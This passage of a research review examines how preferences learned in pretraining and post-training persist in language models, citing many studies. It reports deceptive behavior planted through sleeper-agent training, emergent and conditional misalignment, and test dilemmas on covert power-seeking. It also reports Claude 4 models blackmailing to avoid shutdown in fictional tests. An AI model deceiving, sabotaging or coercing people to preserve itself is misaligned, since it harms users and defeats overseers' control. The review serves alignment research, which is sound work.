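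Young proposes penalizing a model for failing to turn back towards safety, at every position and after many kinds of bad beginning. Once the outcome is settled, the optimum is again a reweighting of the base model, which adds a constant to the log-odds of turning back. If the base model would turn back 1 per cent of the time, adding 5 to the log-odds raises this to 60 per cent. If the penalty shrinks by 1 per cent per token, the probability of turning back at the hundredth token is 6 per cent. Qi and colleagues had already used a similar method, training models on responses that begin badly and then return to a refusal. This increased the KL divergence at later tokens and often made the safeguards more robust.

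Other researchers propose different causes. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues find that the difference between preferred and rejected responses in preference data is often concentrated in the early tokens. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes shallow safety training to next-token training in general, arguing that early tokens influence every later prediction and so receive stronger gradients. If this were the main cause, safety training should be shallow whatever the examples contain.

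Two recent methods suggest that the content of training matters more. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes current safety training as shallow, but trains a model to assess the conversation before deciding how to respond. The resulting change is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains models to reason about safety, and reports that their KL divergence from the base model stays high throughout responses to safety prompts but low on general prompts. This fits Young's account, since reasoning can delay when the outcome is settled. But KL divergence reflects changes in wording as well as behavior, and a change throughout the response isn't necessarily harder to undo.

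Shallow training can explain why safeguards are fragile without assuming any pull towards pretraining, since later training only has to change a few choices early in a response. It explains the film review results less well, because a review's sentiment doesn't depend on a standard opening.

### Planted behaviors and quick repairs

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained deceptive behavior into language models, and it persisted through safety training. This is a counterexample to the idea that later training generally pulls models back towards pretraining, since that pull should also erase unwanted behaviors that researchers had added by fine-tuning.

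In other cases, a bad behavior disappears quickly. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) started with a version of GPT-4o that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Further fine-tuning on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent, a single ambiguous case. A similar number of examples of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5 per cent, even though the insecure code had nothing to do with health.

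This is hard to reconcile with a pull that works only against alignment, but it is compatible with a broader version of elasticity, in which a model returns to its state before the latest small dataset. GPT-4o had been an aligned assistant before it was fine-tuned on the insecure code, and it became one again. However, on a wider set of tests, some bad behaviors had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 training steps, and the model repaired with health advice wrote more insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. OpenAI's researchers caution that light fine-tuning may not fix other kinds of misalignment.

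In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of misalignment that ordinary tests would miss. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The resulting model gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When a system prompt asked it to format its answers as Python strings, a format that resembled the insecure-code training, the rate was about ten times higher, though still only 0.41 per cent, or roughly ten answers out of 2,400. GPT-4o without the fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers. The researchers found the same pattern in DeepSeek-V3.1.

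Good examples removed far more of the behavior when they came after the insecure code than when they were mixed in with it from the start. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed the two kinds of example in a single training run, with 20 per cent insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers 22.3 per cent of the time under the same system prompt and less than 0.4 per cent of the time without it. The compression theory behind elasticity does not account for this effect of order, because it includes only the amount of each kind of data.

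## What a deep preference would be, and what has been measured

The traces of misalignment in GPT-4o surfaced only under a code-like format, so whether a tendency seems to be gone can depend on the test. Any claim that a model has, or has lost, a lasting preference can depend on the test in the same way.

A tendency is a deep preference if it passes four tests:

- It holds across prompts, including new phrasings, topics and formats.
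- It survives contrary training, meaning examples or rewards that favor the opposite behavior.
- It resists intervention on the finished model, such as a contrary instruction, a vector added to the activations or a small edit to the weights.
- It returns after a disturbance. If someone suppresses it and then trains the model on unrelated material, it comes back.

None of these four tests shows where the preference came from, because a habit learned in SFT could pass them all and one learned in pretraining could fail them all.

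### When the tests disagree

Suppose one model refuses 99.99 per cent of the time when a user asks "How do I pick a lock?" but only 0.01 per cent of the time when the user writes "Describe how a locksmith opens a lock." Another model refuses 60 per cent of the time with either phrasing. In an evaluation that used the two phrasings equally often, the models would refuse 50 and 60 per cent of the time, and evaluators might conclude that the models are similar.

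The steady model does better across prompts, since rephrasing the request doesn't change its behavior, but the phrasing-sensitive model is harder to train out of refusing the "How do I" question. Cutting refusals of that question to 50 per cent requires a KL divergence of 3.9 nats in the phrasing-sensitive model and only 0.02 nats in the steady one. Reinforcement learning would also struggle to find a compliant answer to reward in the phrasing-sensitive model, which gives one only once in 10,000 attempts.

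The result also depends on how researchers describe the tendency. The phrasing-sensitive model's behavior is shallow if they describe it as a reluctance to help with lock-picking, because rewording the request removes it, but the same behavior could pass every test if they describe it as a rule against answering "How do I" questions about locks. Researchers therefore need to define the preference before they test it. A single depth score would also hide the disagreement between tests.

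### The values that reward models inherit

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. They replace the part that predicts tokens with one that outputs a single score, then train the model on comparisons between responses. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) investigated how much the original language model still affects the scores after this training.

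Ten leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama 3 models and four on Google's Gemma 2, each scored one-word answers to 54 prompts. Half the prompts were versions of "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and half asked for the worst thing. A dictionary from psychology identified words about agency, meaning individual goals ("success", "freedom"), and words about communion, meaning relationships ("love", "friends").

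The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When the prompt asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed, so the models weren't just giving one kind of word high scores regardless of the question. The difference between the two groups was medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations. But both groups had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 and 2.3.

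A dictionary of moral terms gave less clear results. For example, the Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher than the Gemma-based ones did, both as the best thing and as the worst, so the higher ranking is hard to interpret as valuing authority.

To find the source, Christian and colleagues examined the probabilities that two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, gave to 82 of the agency and communion nouns. Both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained versions showed the same split as the reward models.

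They also used the idea of an implicit reward to ask what reward would turn Gemma into Llama. Such a reward always exists, but the words that it scores highest and lowest are informative. The plain log-ratio of the two probabilities is a poor guide, because it can be huge for junk tokens that neither model would ever produce. The researchers therefore weighted it by the average probability:

score = ½(p + q)(ln q − ln p),

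where *p* is Gemma's probability for the token and *q* is Llama's. A junk token with probabilities of 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁶ has a log-ratio of 13.8 but a score of only 0.000007. A word with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6 has a log-ratio of 1.1 and a score of 0.44.

For the "greatest thing ever" prompt, the token "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" scored lowest, apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size.

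These results are some evidence that the lean holds across prompts. But the 54 prompts are all rewordings of one question or its opposite, and the answers are single words, so the results don't establish that a Llama-based reward model would favor independence in, say, advice about a marriage.

### Ordinary data and contrary data

The published reward models also differed in size and training, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical data and settings. In a run with about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two was widest at the start and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. Across runs of different sizes, the data did little to offset the difference until there were roughly 100,000 pairs or more. The results were similar whichever of two datasets the pairs came from.

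Two comparisons suggest that 100,000 pairs will not always be enough. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B leaned towards communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. Its gap with the other models had not closed after about 100,000 pairs, and in the 77,000-pair run the gap seemed to widen. Published reward models based on Gemma and Llama still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers used a method that preserves the underlying model's ability to generate text, and this method may have preserved the model's leanings too.

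The lean most likely comes from pretraining, since the pretrained models already show it. But the controlled runs started from instruction-tuned models, so the companies' post-training could have contributed to the size of the gap.

The pairs were general-purpose comparisons of responses, and nobody had chosen them to favor communion in Llama or agency in Gemma. A lean can survive training on a lot of data that hardly bears on it, so the results also don't show that the lean survived contrary training.

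Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, used data that did push the other way. They started with a Llama-based reward model trained on 26 million pairs, which never preferred the harmful answer in 799 test pairs covering eight subjects. They then fine-tuned it on 1,000 pairs of medical answers, with the harmful answer marked as better. Afterwards, it preferred the harmful answer in 87.6 per cent of the test pairs, although its overall score on a standard benchmark fell only from 83.8 to 78.5.

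A thousand pairs that opposed one preference reversed it, while tens of thousands of ordinary pairs left another in place. The experiments differ in both the origin of the preference and the direction of the data, so they don't show that preferences from pretraining are deeper than later ones. A fairer comparison would use 1,000 pairs chosen to oppose the lean towards agency or communion, but Christian and colleagues did not try this.

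Puri and Prakash also trained a control model on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers, with the politer answer in each pair marked as better. The model still scored the harmless answer higher in about 90 per cent of test pairs, but its average margin shrank from 37 points to 3. Training that has nothing to do with harm can therefore greatly weaken a preference against harmful answers. A test that recorded only which answer scored higher would miss most of this change.

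### How pretraining can enter the formula twice

In the formula for KL-penalized training, the reference model's energy carries the influence of pretraining, and the reward is supposed to carry human judgment. If the reward model has inherited a lean, this division fails. Let the reward be h(y) + b(y), where *h* reflects the raters' judgments and *b* is the inherited lean. The new energy is then

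E\*(y) = E₀(y) − h(y)/β − b(y)/β + constant.

Pretraining now affects both E₀ and *b*. Suppose the reference model assigns "love" twice the probability of "freedom" and raters like the two answers equally, but a reward model built on the same pretrained model scores "love" 0.1 higher.

| β | Odds of "love" to "freedom", unbiased reward | Odds with the inherited lean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 2.2 to 1 |
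| 0.1 | 2 to 1 | 5.4 to 1 |
| 0.05 | 2 to 1 | 14.8 to 1 |

Lowering β usually weakens pretraining's influence, but in this example it strengthens it. Christian and colleagues write that regularization "addresses only half the problem" because removing the reference model from the target, as Xiao and colleagues proposed, would eliminate E₀ but leave *b*.

The reward model and the language model can also come from different companies. If a Llama model were trained with a Gemma-based reward model, Gemma's pretraining would push it towards communion. DPO has no separate reward model, so bias can't enter this way unless another model judged the comparisons. Christian and colleagues did not train language models on their biased rewards, so the size of the effect in a finished assistant is unknown.

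### Kindness and candor in two model families

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, found a similar persistence in language models themselves. They used a model of polite speech that psychologists had developed for people. In a typical scenario, someone has baked a cake that deserves one star out of five and asks how it tasted. The speaker picks one of eight descriptions, such as "not amazing", with probability

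P(description) ∝ exp(α × (w₁ × information + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × appearance)).

Here "appearance" measures how well the description conveys the balance of candor and kindness that the speaker wants to project. This is again a Boltzmann distribution, but the energy now has parts with a psychological meaning. The researchers could estimate the three weights and the balance a language model projects from the model's choices.

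The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each of two feedback datasets with each of two algorithms, DPO and PPO (a standard algorithm for RLHF). As expected, UltraFeedback, which emphasizes truthfulness and following instructions, raised the weight on information, while HH-RLHF, which emphasizes harmlessness, raised the weight on kindness. Most of the change in these weights happened in the first quarter of training. But Qwen kept a higher weight on information than Llama throughout training, with both datasets and both algorithms.

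The one exception was PPO, which brought the projected balance to about the same value in all four of its runs. These runs used the same reward model, ArmoRM, which could explain the similar values. ArmoRM is built on Llama 3 and was one of the ten reward models that Christian and colleagues tested.

Murthy and colleagues attribute the lasting gap to the base model and its pretraining data. But their starting models had already been instruction-tuned, so the experiment can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of each company's later training. The feedback also wasn't designed to reverse either model's lean.

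They tested resistance to intervention in other models, including Claude Sonnet 3.7 and several from Google and OpenAI. A system prompt of a sentence or two, asking the model to make people feel good or to be informative, was enough to override any default balance between those goals. It changed the weights the model placed on them much more than similar instructions changed those of human participants.

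### The stances that SFT sets

In *Value Drifts*, preference training barely changed the stances left by SFT. The paper also shows how SFT produced those stances. The researchers asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics and had GPT-4o classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. They fine-tuned the same base models on either WildChat, which contains real conversations with a chatbot, or Alpaca, which contains synthetic instructions and answers. About 72 per cent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, while 67 per cent of Alpaca's were supportive.

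The models' stances depended on the data they were trained on. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat raised its share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, and the change was nearly complete after 9 per cent of the training. Training on Alpaca left the share of neutral answers almost unchanged and raised the share of supportive ones by 15 points. Neither dataset was created to teach opinions about immigration.

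The researchers also found that the preference datasets had so little effect because their preferred and rejected responses mostly took the same stance and differed in style, such as length or tone, so different stances received nearly equal rewards.

To test this explanation, they had a larger model write a supportive and an opposed response to each of 9,453 prompts. When the supportive response was the preferred one, DPO raised the Llama model's support on immigration by 53 points. SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, raised it by 15 points, and PPO did not change it. When the opposed response was the preferred one, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition. Whether the stances survived contrary training therefore depended on the algorithm.

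The researchers attribute PPO's lack of effect to its KL penalty, and reducing the penalty's weight, β, did allow larger changes. PPO may also have had little effect because too few samples took the winning stance. For DPO, they report that a larger β allowed larger changes. According to the formula for the optimum, a larger β should lead to smaller changes, so those runs probably stopped well short of the optimum.

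Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports a similar result for much larger models. The researchers applied only the SFT stage to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the production models, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. The two versions of each model behaved very similarly on ethical dilemmas, harmful requests and programming tasks that offered a chance to cheat. The researchers credit pretraining and SFT together, because the comparison can't separate their effects. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, reports that removing examples with an undesirable trait from the SFT data often works surprisingly poorly, so a trait can emerge during SFT without coming mainly from the examples that display it.

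SFT can also increase sycophancy. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) examines cases where a model knows the right answer but a cue in the prompt, such as the user's opinion, points to another. Base models almost never followed the cue. In a comparison of released training stages, the rate of following it rose from 5.3 per cent in the base model to 57.7 per cent after SFT. This counts as elicitation under Li and Liu's definition, because a behavior that occurs 5.3 per cent of the time is easy to find by sampling, but most of the tendency that a developer would later want to remove came from SFT.

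The findings of *Value Drifts* conflict with those of *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, which ranks 265 values in Olmo 3 7B at each stage of training, using requests that set two values against each other. The ranking changed a good deal during SFT, but also during DPO, which used the developers' own preference data. SFT moved safety-related values up the ranking, and DPO moved them back down.

Part of the disagreement may come from refusals. For some values, the response that favors them most is usually a refusal, so one change in a model's willingness to refuse can shift many values at once. When the researchers built a version of the test without refusals, the values still moved together, though less strongly. The responses in Olmo's preference pairs may also have differed in how readily they complied with requests, even if those in typical pairs do not differ in their stance on immigration.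 In that case, both results are consistent with preference training changing the values on which the preferred and rejected responses differ.

### Installing an opinion and trying to remove it

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed tests of persistence. They used American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, have different majority answers. They made 11 training sets in which the share of answers from one group ran from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10. They then trained three base models in five ways: SFT alone, SFT followed by DPO, SFT followed by reinforcement learning with GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order.

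SFT installed these preferences. Before SFT, the base models picked the first option listed for at least 94.9 per cent of the questions, regardless of its content, so their answers weren't evidence of opinions. The experiments therefore measure how well later training can remove preferences that earlier post-training added, and provide no evidence about preferences from pretraining.

The installed opinions partly persisted across prompts. On questions that the training data didn't cover, the models also moved towards the group that dominated the data, but less than on the covered questions.

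To test training against an existing preference, Liu and colleagues started with 11 Llama models whose preferences ranged from entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. A second round of SFT on roughly balanced data could bring any of them to an even balance. DPO on balanced data left the models close to where they had started, and removing an extreme preference required data in which a clear majority of answers opposed it. Some models trained with GRPO never reached an even balance, whatever the data. Using both DPO and GRPO generally preserved even more of the original preference. With DPO before GRPO, 4 of the 11 Llama models, 5 of 11 Qwen models and 8 of 11 OLMo models never reached balance. With GRPO before DPO, the numbers were 3, 7 and 0, so the effect of the order depended on the model family.

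The energy formula explains the DPO result well. Suppose the reference model gives the Republican answer 99 times the probability of the Democratic one. If each answer is preferred in half of the training comparisons, their rewards are equal and the optimum keeps the ratio of 99 to 1. At β = 0.1, the value Liu and colleagues used, reaching even odds requires a reward difference of 0.1 × ln 99, or 0.46, which corresponds to preferring the Democratic answer in 61 per cent of comparisons. SFT has no reference model in its objective, so it fits the new data directly.

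The formula can't explain the GRPO result in the same way, because Liu and colleagues set GRPO's KL penalty to zero. Sampling is a more likely cause. GRPO learns from differences in reward among eight sampled answers, and a model with a strong preference usually chooses the same option all eight times.

The contrast between SFT and the other methods may be partly an artifact of the learning rate, which was 40 times higher for SFT than for DPO and GRPO. The second round of SFT might have erased the old preferences because it took larger steps. Comparing the methods at matched learning rates, or at an equal KL divergence from the starting model, would show how much the objective itself matters.

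### Preferences with the same strength and different histories

Liu and colleagues then tried to push models away from their opinions in five ways. They quoted an endorsement of the other group's answer, told the model to ignore earlier instructions and give that answer, or added a steering vector to its activations. They also edited its weights, either by halving the weight change from the last training stage or by fine-tuning on 40 opposing examples. The flip rate is the share of the model's answers matching the favored group's that switched to the other group's.

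The table covers Llama models that favored Democratic answers after two training stages but differed in what they favored after the first.

| Preference after the first stage | Endorsement | Order to switch | Steering vector | Last change halved | 40 opposing examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 9% | 39% | 30% | 13% | 29% |
| Democratic | 2% | 14% | 8% | 1% | 26% |
| Republican | 1% | 2% | 5% | 59% | 37% |

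The models that had switched from Republican to Democratic answers were the hardest to move with a prompt or a steering vector and the easiest to move by editing their weights, so the tests for a deep preference disagree in real models too. Prompting alone would make their Democratic preference look like the most secure of the three, but halving the last weight change reversed most of it.

The test itself partly produces that high figure. Removing half of the last stage brings back Republican answers in a model that switched, because that stage made it Democratic, whereas the last stage contributed less to the preference of a model that was Democratic all along. Fine-tuning on opposing examples avoids this problem, and it also changed more answers in the models that had switched. The difference is larger in models with three training stages, where 40 examples flipped 83 per cent of answers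 in those that had switched from Republican to Democratic and 28 per cent in those that had stayed Democratic. The Qwen and OLMo models showed broadly the same dependence on training history for every intervention except the steering vector.

The preferences also showed up in answers to questions that didn't ask for opinions. Liu and colleagues took pairs of models with opposite leanings, had them answer questions in mathematics, general knowledge and common-sense reasoning, and then trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models moved towards their teachers' political, educational or religious leanings, although the training data contained no opinion questions.

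### Where the evidence conflicts and where it is missing

No study ran all four tests, and the preferences they examined have different origins.

| Study | Likely origin of the preference | Across prompts | Contrary training | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian and colleagues | Pretraining | Held over 54 versions of one question | Ordinary data only | Not tested |
| Puri and Prakash | Earlier post-training | Held over eight subjects | Reversed by 1,000 pairs | Not tested |
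| Murthy and colleagues | Pretraining or instruction tuning | Tested on polite speech only | Ordinary data only | Prompts had large effects, in other models |
| *Value Drifts* | SFT | Measured on 11 topics | Depended on the algorithm | Not tested |
| Liu and colleagues | SFT | Held partly on new questions | Depended on the method | Depended on training history |

None of these studies tested whether a preference returns after being disturbed, so the table has no column for it. The closest test was halving the last training change, but that removes part of the update directly instead of checking whether the old preference comes back by itself. The elasticity experiments also didn't include a stage of training on unrelated text.

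Differences between base models can persist even if SFT sets a model's values, because the two findings concern different comparisons. *Value Drifts* compares one base model after two kinds of SFT, while Murthy and colleagues compare two model families after the same training. If SFT moved both Llama and Qwen 30 points towards neutrality, each would have changed a great deal, but a 10-point gap between them could remain.

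The two findings would conflict only if SFT made every model behave alike. The second round of SFT roughly did this in Liu and colleagues' experiments, but that was on questions the training data covered directly. Christian and colleagues measured a lean that their preference data hardly addressed, and the starting model still affected it after tens of thousands of pairs. Pretraining may therefore have the most influence on matters that later training data do not settle. These include most of what people ask a general assistant, since any set of examples covers only a small part of it.

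## Changing the prior: alignment through pretraining data

The studies of inherited leanings compared models from different companies, which differ in much more than their pretraining data. A more direct test of whether pretraining limits later training is to change the pretraining data, keep the post-training the same, and see whether the finished models differ.

Under the energy formula, a difference between two base models should survive reward training, because the same reward and β shift both models' log-odds equally. Suppose one base model flatters a poet 80 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent, so the odds of flattery are four times as high in the first. If reward training cuts the first model's rate to 20 per cent, it should cut the second's to 6 per cent, leaving the odds still four times as high in the first. SFT could close the gap, but only on the prompts its examples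 cover.

### Labeling and rewriting harmful text

Korbak, Shi and colleagues made an early attempt to build preferences into pretraining in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). They scored pretraining text by how well it fitted human preferences and trained models to predict text given its score, so that a user could ask for text of the preferred kind. In models of around 100 million parameters, this produced less toxic output than fine-tuning did.

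By Bayes' rule, asking the model for text with a good score weights each text in its distribution by that text's chance of earning a good score. RLHF reweights the distribution in much the same way, but uses exp(r/β) as the weight.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to models of 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web text for harm and had a language model rewrite the moderately harmful text to explain the risks. They turned the worst text into dialogues in which someone refuses a harmful request, then turned those into articles on ethics. They also inserted a warning tag throughout harmful passages. During generation, a search procedure can drop any continuation that makes the tag likely.

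The standard base model gave harmful continuations to 44 per cent of test prompts, and the safety-pretrained model to 11 per cent. After instruction tuning that included refusals, Maini and colleagues describe the rates of all their models as near zero, so a test at that point would have suggested that pretraining no longer mattered. The difference returned when they fine-tuned the models on school mathematics.

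| Pretraining data | Harmful replies after the mathematics training |
|---|---|
| All web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| With rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| With refusals as well | 25.1% |
| With articles on ethics as well | 20.0% |

Adding the warning tag and the search lowered the rate to about 8 per cent. Removing harmful text without replacing it raised it, perhaps because a model that has never seen harmful requests has trouble recognizing them.

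Maini and colleagues conclude that post-training doesn't remove what a model learned in pretraining. Their result fits that conclusion, but it could occur without any pull back towards pretraining, because two models that rarely comply with harmful requests can still differ greatly in their log-odds of complying. If one complies with 1 per cent of harmful requests and the other with 0.01 per cent, a test of a few hundred requests could easily miss the difference. Adding 4 to the log-odds of both would raise the first rate to 36 per cent and the second to only 0.5 per cent.

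The safety-pretrained models also had more safety training overall. They were trained on refusal dialogues, which look much like SFT data, throughout pretraining as well as afterwards.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same kinds of data to test whether models learn safety more deeply when they learn it earlier. They first trained models only on safe text, then added the rewritten text and refusals after 0, 20 or 60 per cent of the 600 billion training tokens, or not at all. With ordinary sampling, the base and instruction-tuned models were safest when these additions started at 20 or 60 per cent. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at 20 per cent worked best. Starting at zero was best only with the tag-guided search, which depends on a strong association between the tag and harmful text.

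A later start also means less safety data, so the experiment doesn't isolate timing. But the models trained on safety data from the beginning received the most of it and were not the safest under ordinary sampling, so neither starting earlier nor using more safety data was reliably better.

### Text about AI systems

Web text includes many accounts of AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model told that it is an AI might predict that it will behave the same way. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by changing only the text about AI in the models' training data.

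They define the alignment prior as the distribution over aligned and misaligned behaviors that a base model draws from when a prompt asks it to act as a particular persona. To compute it, one would fix a prompt such as "You are an AI assistant" and separately add up the base model's probabilities for all aligned responses and all misaligned ones. A model can have different alignment priors for an AI assistant and a pirate. The term is therefore narrower than the "prior" in the energy formula, which covers every response to every prompt.

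Tice and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of higher-quality material. For one model, they replaced about 9 per cent of the documents to remove most text about AI. For others, they added synthetic articles, papers and stories in which an AI faces a dilemma and chooses well or badly. These made up about 1 per cent of the training tokens.

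Each test question posed a dilemma with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. Another 1,503 questions, based on a textbook, had no matching documents. All the models then went through the same post-training, with SFT on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on about 270,000 preference pairs.

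The table gives the share of misaligned choices. "At the end" means the documents appeared only in an extra billion tokens after the rest of pretraining, and made up half of those tokens.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Base model | After post-training | After post-training, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 34.9% | 29.2% |
| Mostly removed | 30.9% | 30.8% | 24.6% |
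| Bad examples added throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | 19.0% |
| Bad examples added at the end | 73.5% | 45.7% | 39.0% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.6% |
| Good examples added at the end | 0.9% | 15.2% | 12.6% |

The good examples made a difference that lasted through post-training, including on questions that no document had covered, but the difference shrank. Before post-training, the odds of a misaligned choice were about 8 times as high with ordinary web text as with good examples throughout. Afterwards, they were 3.5 times as high. For good examples at the end, the ratio fell from 89 to 3. The extra billion tokens had produced by far the best base model, but very little of that additional advantage remained.

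The model trained with bad examples throughout ended up better than the one trained on ordinary web text. This is harder to explain, because on a single prompt, identical rewards could never reverse the order of two models. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target. They trained only one model per condition, so the result could also come from chance differences between training runs.

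The post-training was also a fairly weak test of whether the effects of pretraining persist. Its safety examples mostly concerned dangerous or toxic requests, while the dilemmas were about deception and power-seeking. The DPO stage used a β of 5, so under the standard formula a response that 73 per cent of raters prefer gains only 0.2 in log-odds. A reward aimed at the dilemmas might have closed much more of the gap. OLMo 3 7B, an open model with its own pretraining and a longer post-training, made misaligned choices on 15.2 per cent of the same questions, so low rates don't seem to require special documents about AI.

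Multiple-choice answers from a small model may also be weak evidence of how a larger one would act over a long task. The change was narrow, as the good examples barely affected the models' scores on the main dimensions of personality, and post-training removed most of the effect on traits such as manipulativeness. Pretraining also did not protect against emergent misalignment, since every model became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful advice.

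Tice and colleagues also ran the test missing from the elasticity experiments, by training the finished models further on unrelated material. After 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming, the models still made misaligned choices about as often as they had at the end of post-training, rather than returning to their base models' rates. An early draft reported such a return, but the researchers dropped the finding after a longer run. So pretraining can affect how a finished model behaves without making it revert toward its base model when it is trained further.

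### Pretraining on an artificial language

Askin and colleagues had much tighter control over pretraining in their artificial language. Each prompt names a task and then presents a sequence of hidden "steps". A step can appear as any of several strings of tokens, much as people can phrase an idea in several ways. In one task, the "aligned" answer restates the last step and the "misaligned" answer restates the first.

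The researchers pretrained a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 on a mixture of aligned and misaligned answers. They then used SFT to teach it the aligned answers in every task and domain (the artificial counterpart of a topic), and afterwards fine-tuned it on misaligned answers for one task in one domain. Across experiments, they raised the misaligned share of the pretraining answers from 32.5 to 100 per cent.

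For the easiest task, misalignment in the other domains stayed between 15 and 18 per cent. For the hardest task, it rose from 20 to 37 per cent of the rate in the fine-tuning domain. The absolute figures imply that the rate in the fine-tuning domain rose only from about 35 to 41 per cent, so most of the increase in the other domains came from misalignment spreading more widely.

One possible explanation is that SFT taught the aligned answer to the easy task so thoroughly that the pretraining mixture no longer mattered, but left the hard task only partly learned. If so, pretraining would matter most where post-training was least effective. Because the experiment's "misaligned" label is arbitrary, it can't show whether the same holds for honesty or kindness.

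### Alignment by default

A model can learn about good conduct from ordinary human text, without specially written documents. Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* (2026) builds a general view of alignment on this fact. To predict what follows a promise or an accusation, a model has to learn something about what people owe each other. The essay therefore describes post-training as selecting among norms the model has already absorbed, and predicts that a model trained on human text will be partly aligned from the start. It notes that common failures of current models, such as bluffing and cutting corners, look like human failings rather than the pursuit of an alien goal.

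One objection is that the view is hard to refute, because its supporters can credit pretraining for good behavior and dismiss bad behavior as atypical. The essay names two observations that would count against it: a base model whose behavior doesn't become more humanlike when the prompt calls for it, and an agent that is just as easy to align although it has never learned from anything human. These would refute the claim that pretraining contributes norms, but they wouldn't show whether post-training only selects from what the model learned in pretraining. A model could learn from text what honesty is and still need later training to develop a lasting preference for it.

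The Cosmos Institute essay also considers a deeper objection, that modeling norms isn't the same as being bound by them. An actor who can play a saint and a villain equally well isn't necessarily a saint. The essay replies that post-training works because of what the model has already learned about norms. That seems right, but it leaves the disputed question, whether those norms govern the model's behavior, for post-training to settle.

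The base models in *Alignment Pretraining* give the view only modest support. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time, which is close to half. With most text about AI removed from the training data, the figure fell to 31 per cent. Human text in general may therefore lean towards good conduct, and text about AI away from it. According to the essay, this lean should grow as models get larger, but the results cover only one model size, so they can't test that.

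The good behavior of current models also doesn't guarantee that later ones will behave well. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, evhub (2025) considers most current language models pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones.

### Documents and stories after pretraining

Developers can also train an existing base model on documents that resemble pretraining text. Anthropic tried this after its Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional tests, for instance to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suggest that safety training, which was mostly ordinary chat, didn't cover situations where the model acts on its own using tools, so there the model reverted to its "pretraining prior" about what an AI in a dramatic story would do. They think this more likely than that later training accidentally encouraged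 the behavior. Consistent with their explanation, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the test gave the AI a name other than Claude.

If safety training never favored one response over another in such situations, the model's earlier behavior there would never have changed. "Reverted" would then be misleading, because it suggests that something pulled the model back.

Kutasov and colleagues trained base models on stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. They then gave the models a short round of ordinary chat training. The best mixture cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail or aimed at the tests. In a smaller class of model, the improvement from the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning on harmlessness.

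They also tried chat data. The table gives the average rate of misaligned behavior for versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on three tests: blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Further training | Misaligned behavior |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| The same kind of data, with ethical reasoning in the answers | 3% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

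The advice data looked the least like the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. It still worked best for its size, and it gave the best overall result on a broader automated assessment. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the rate was 19 per cent.

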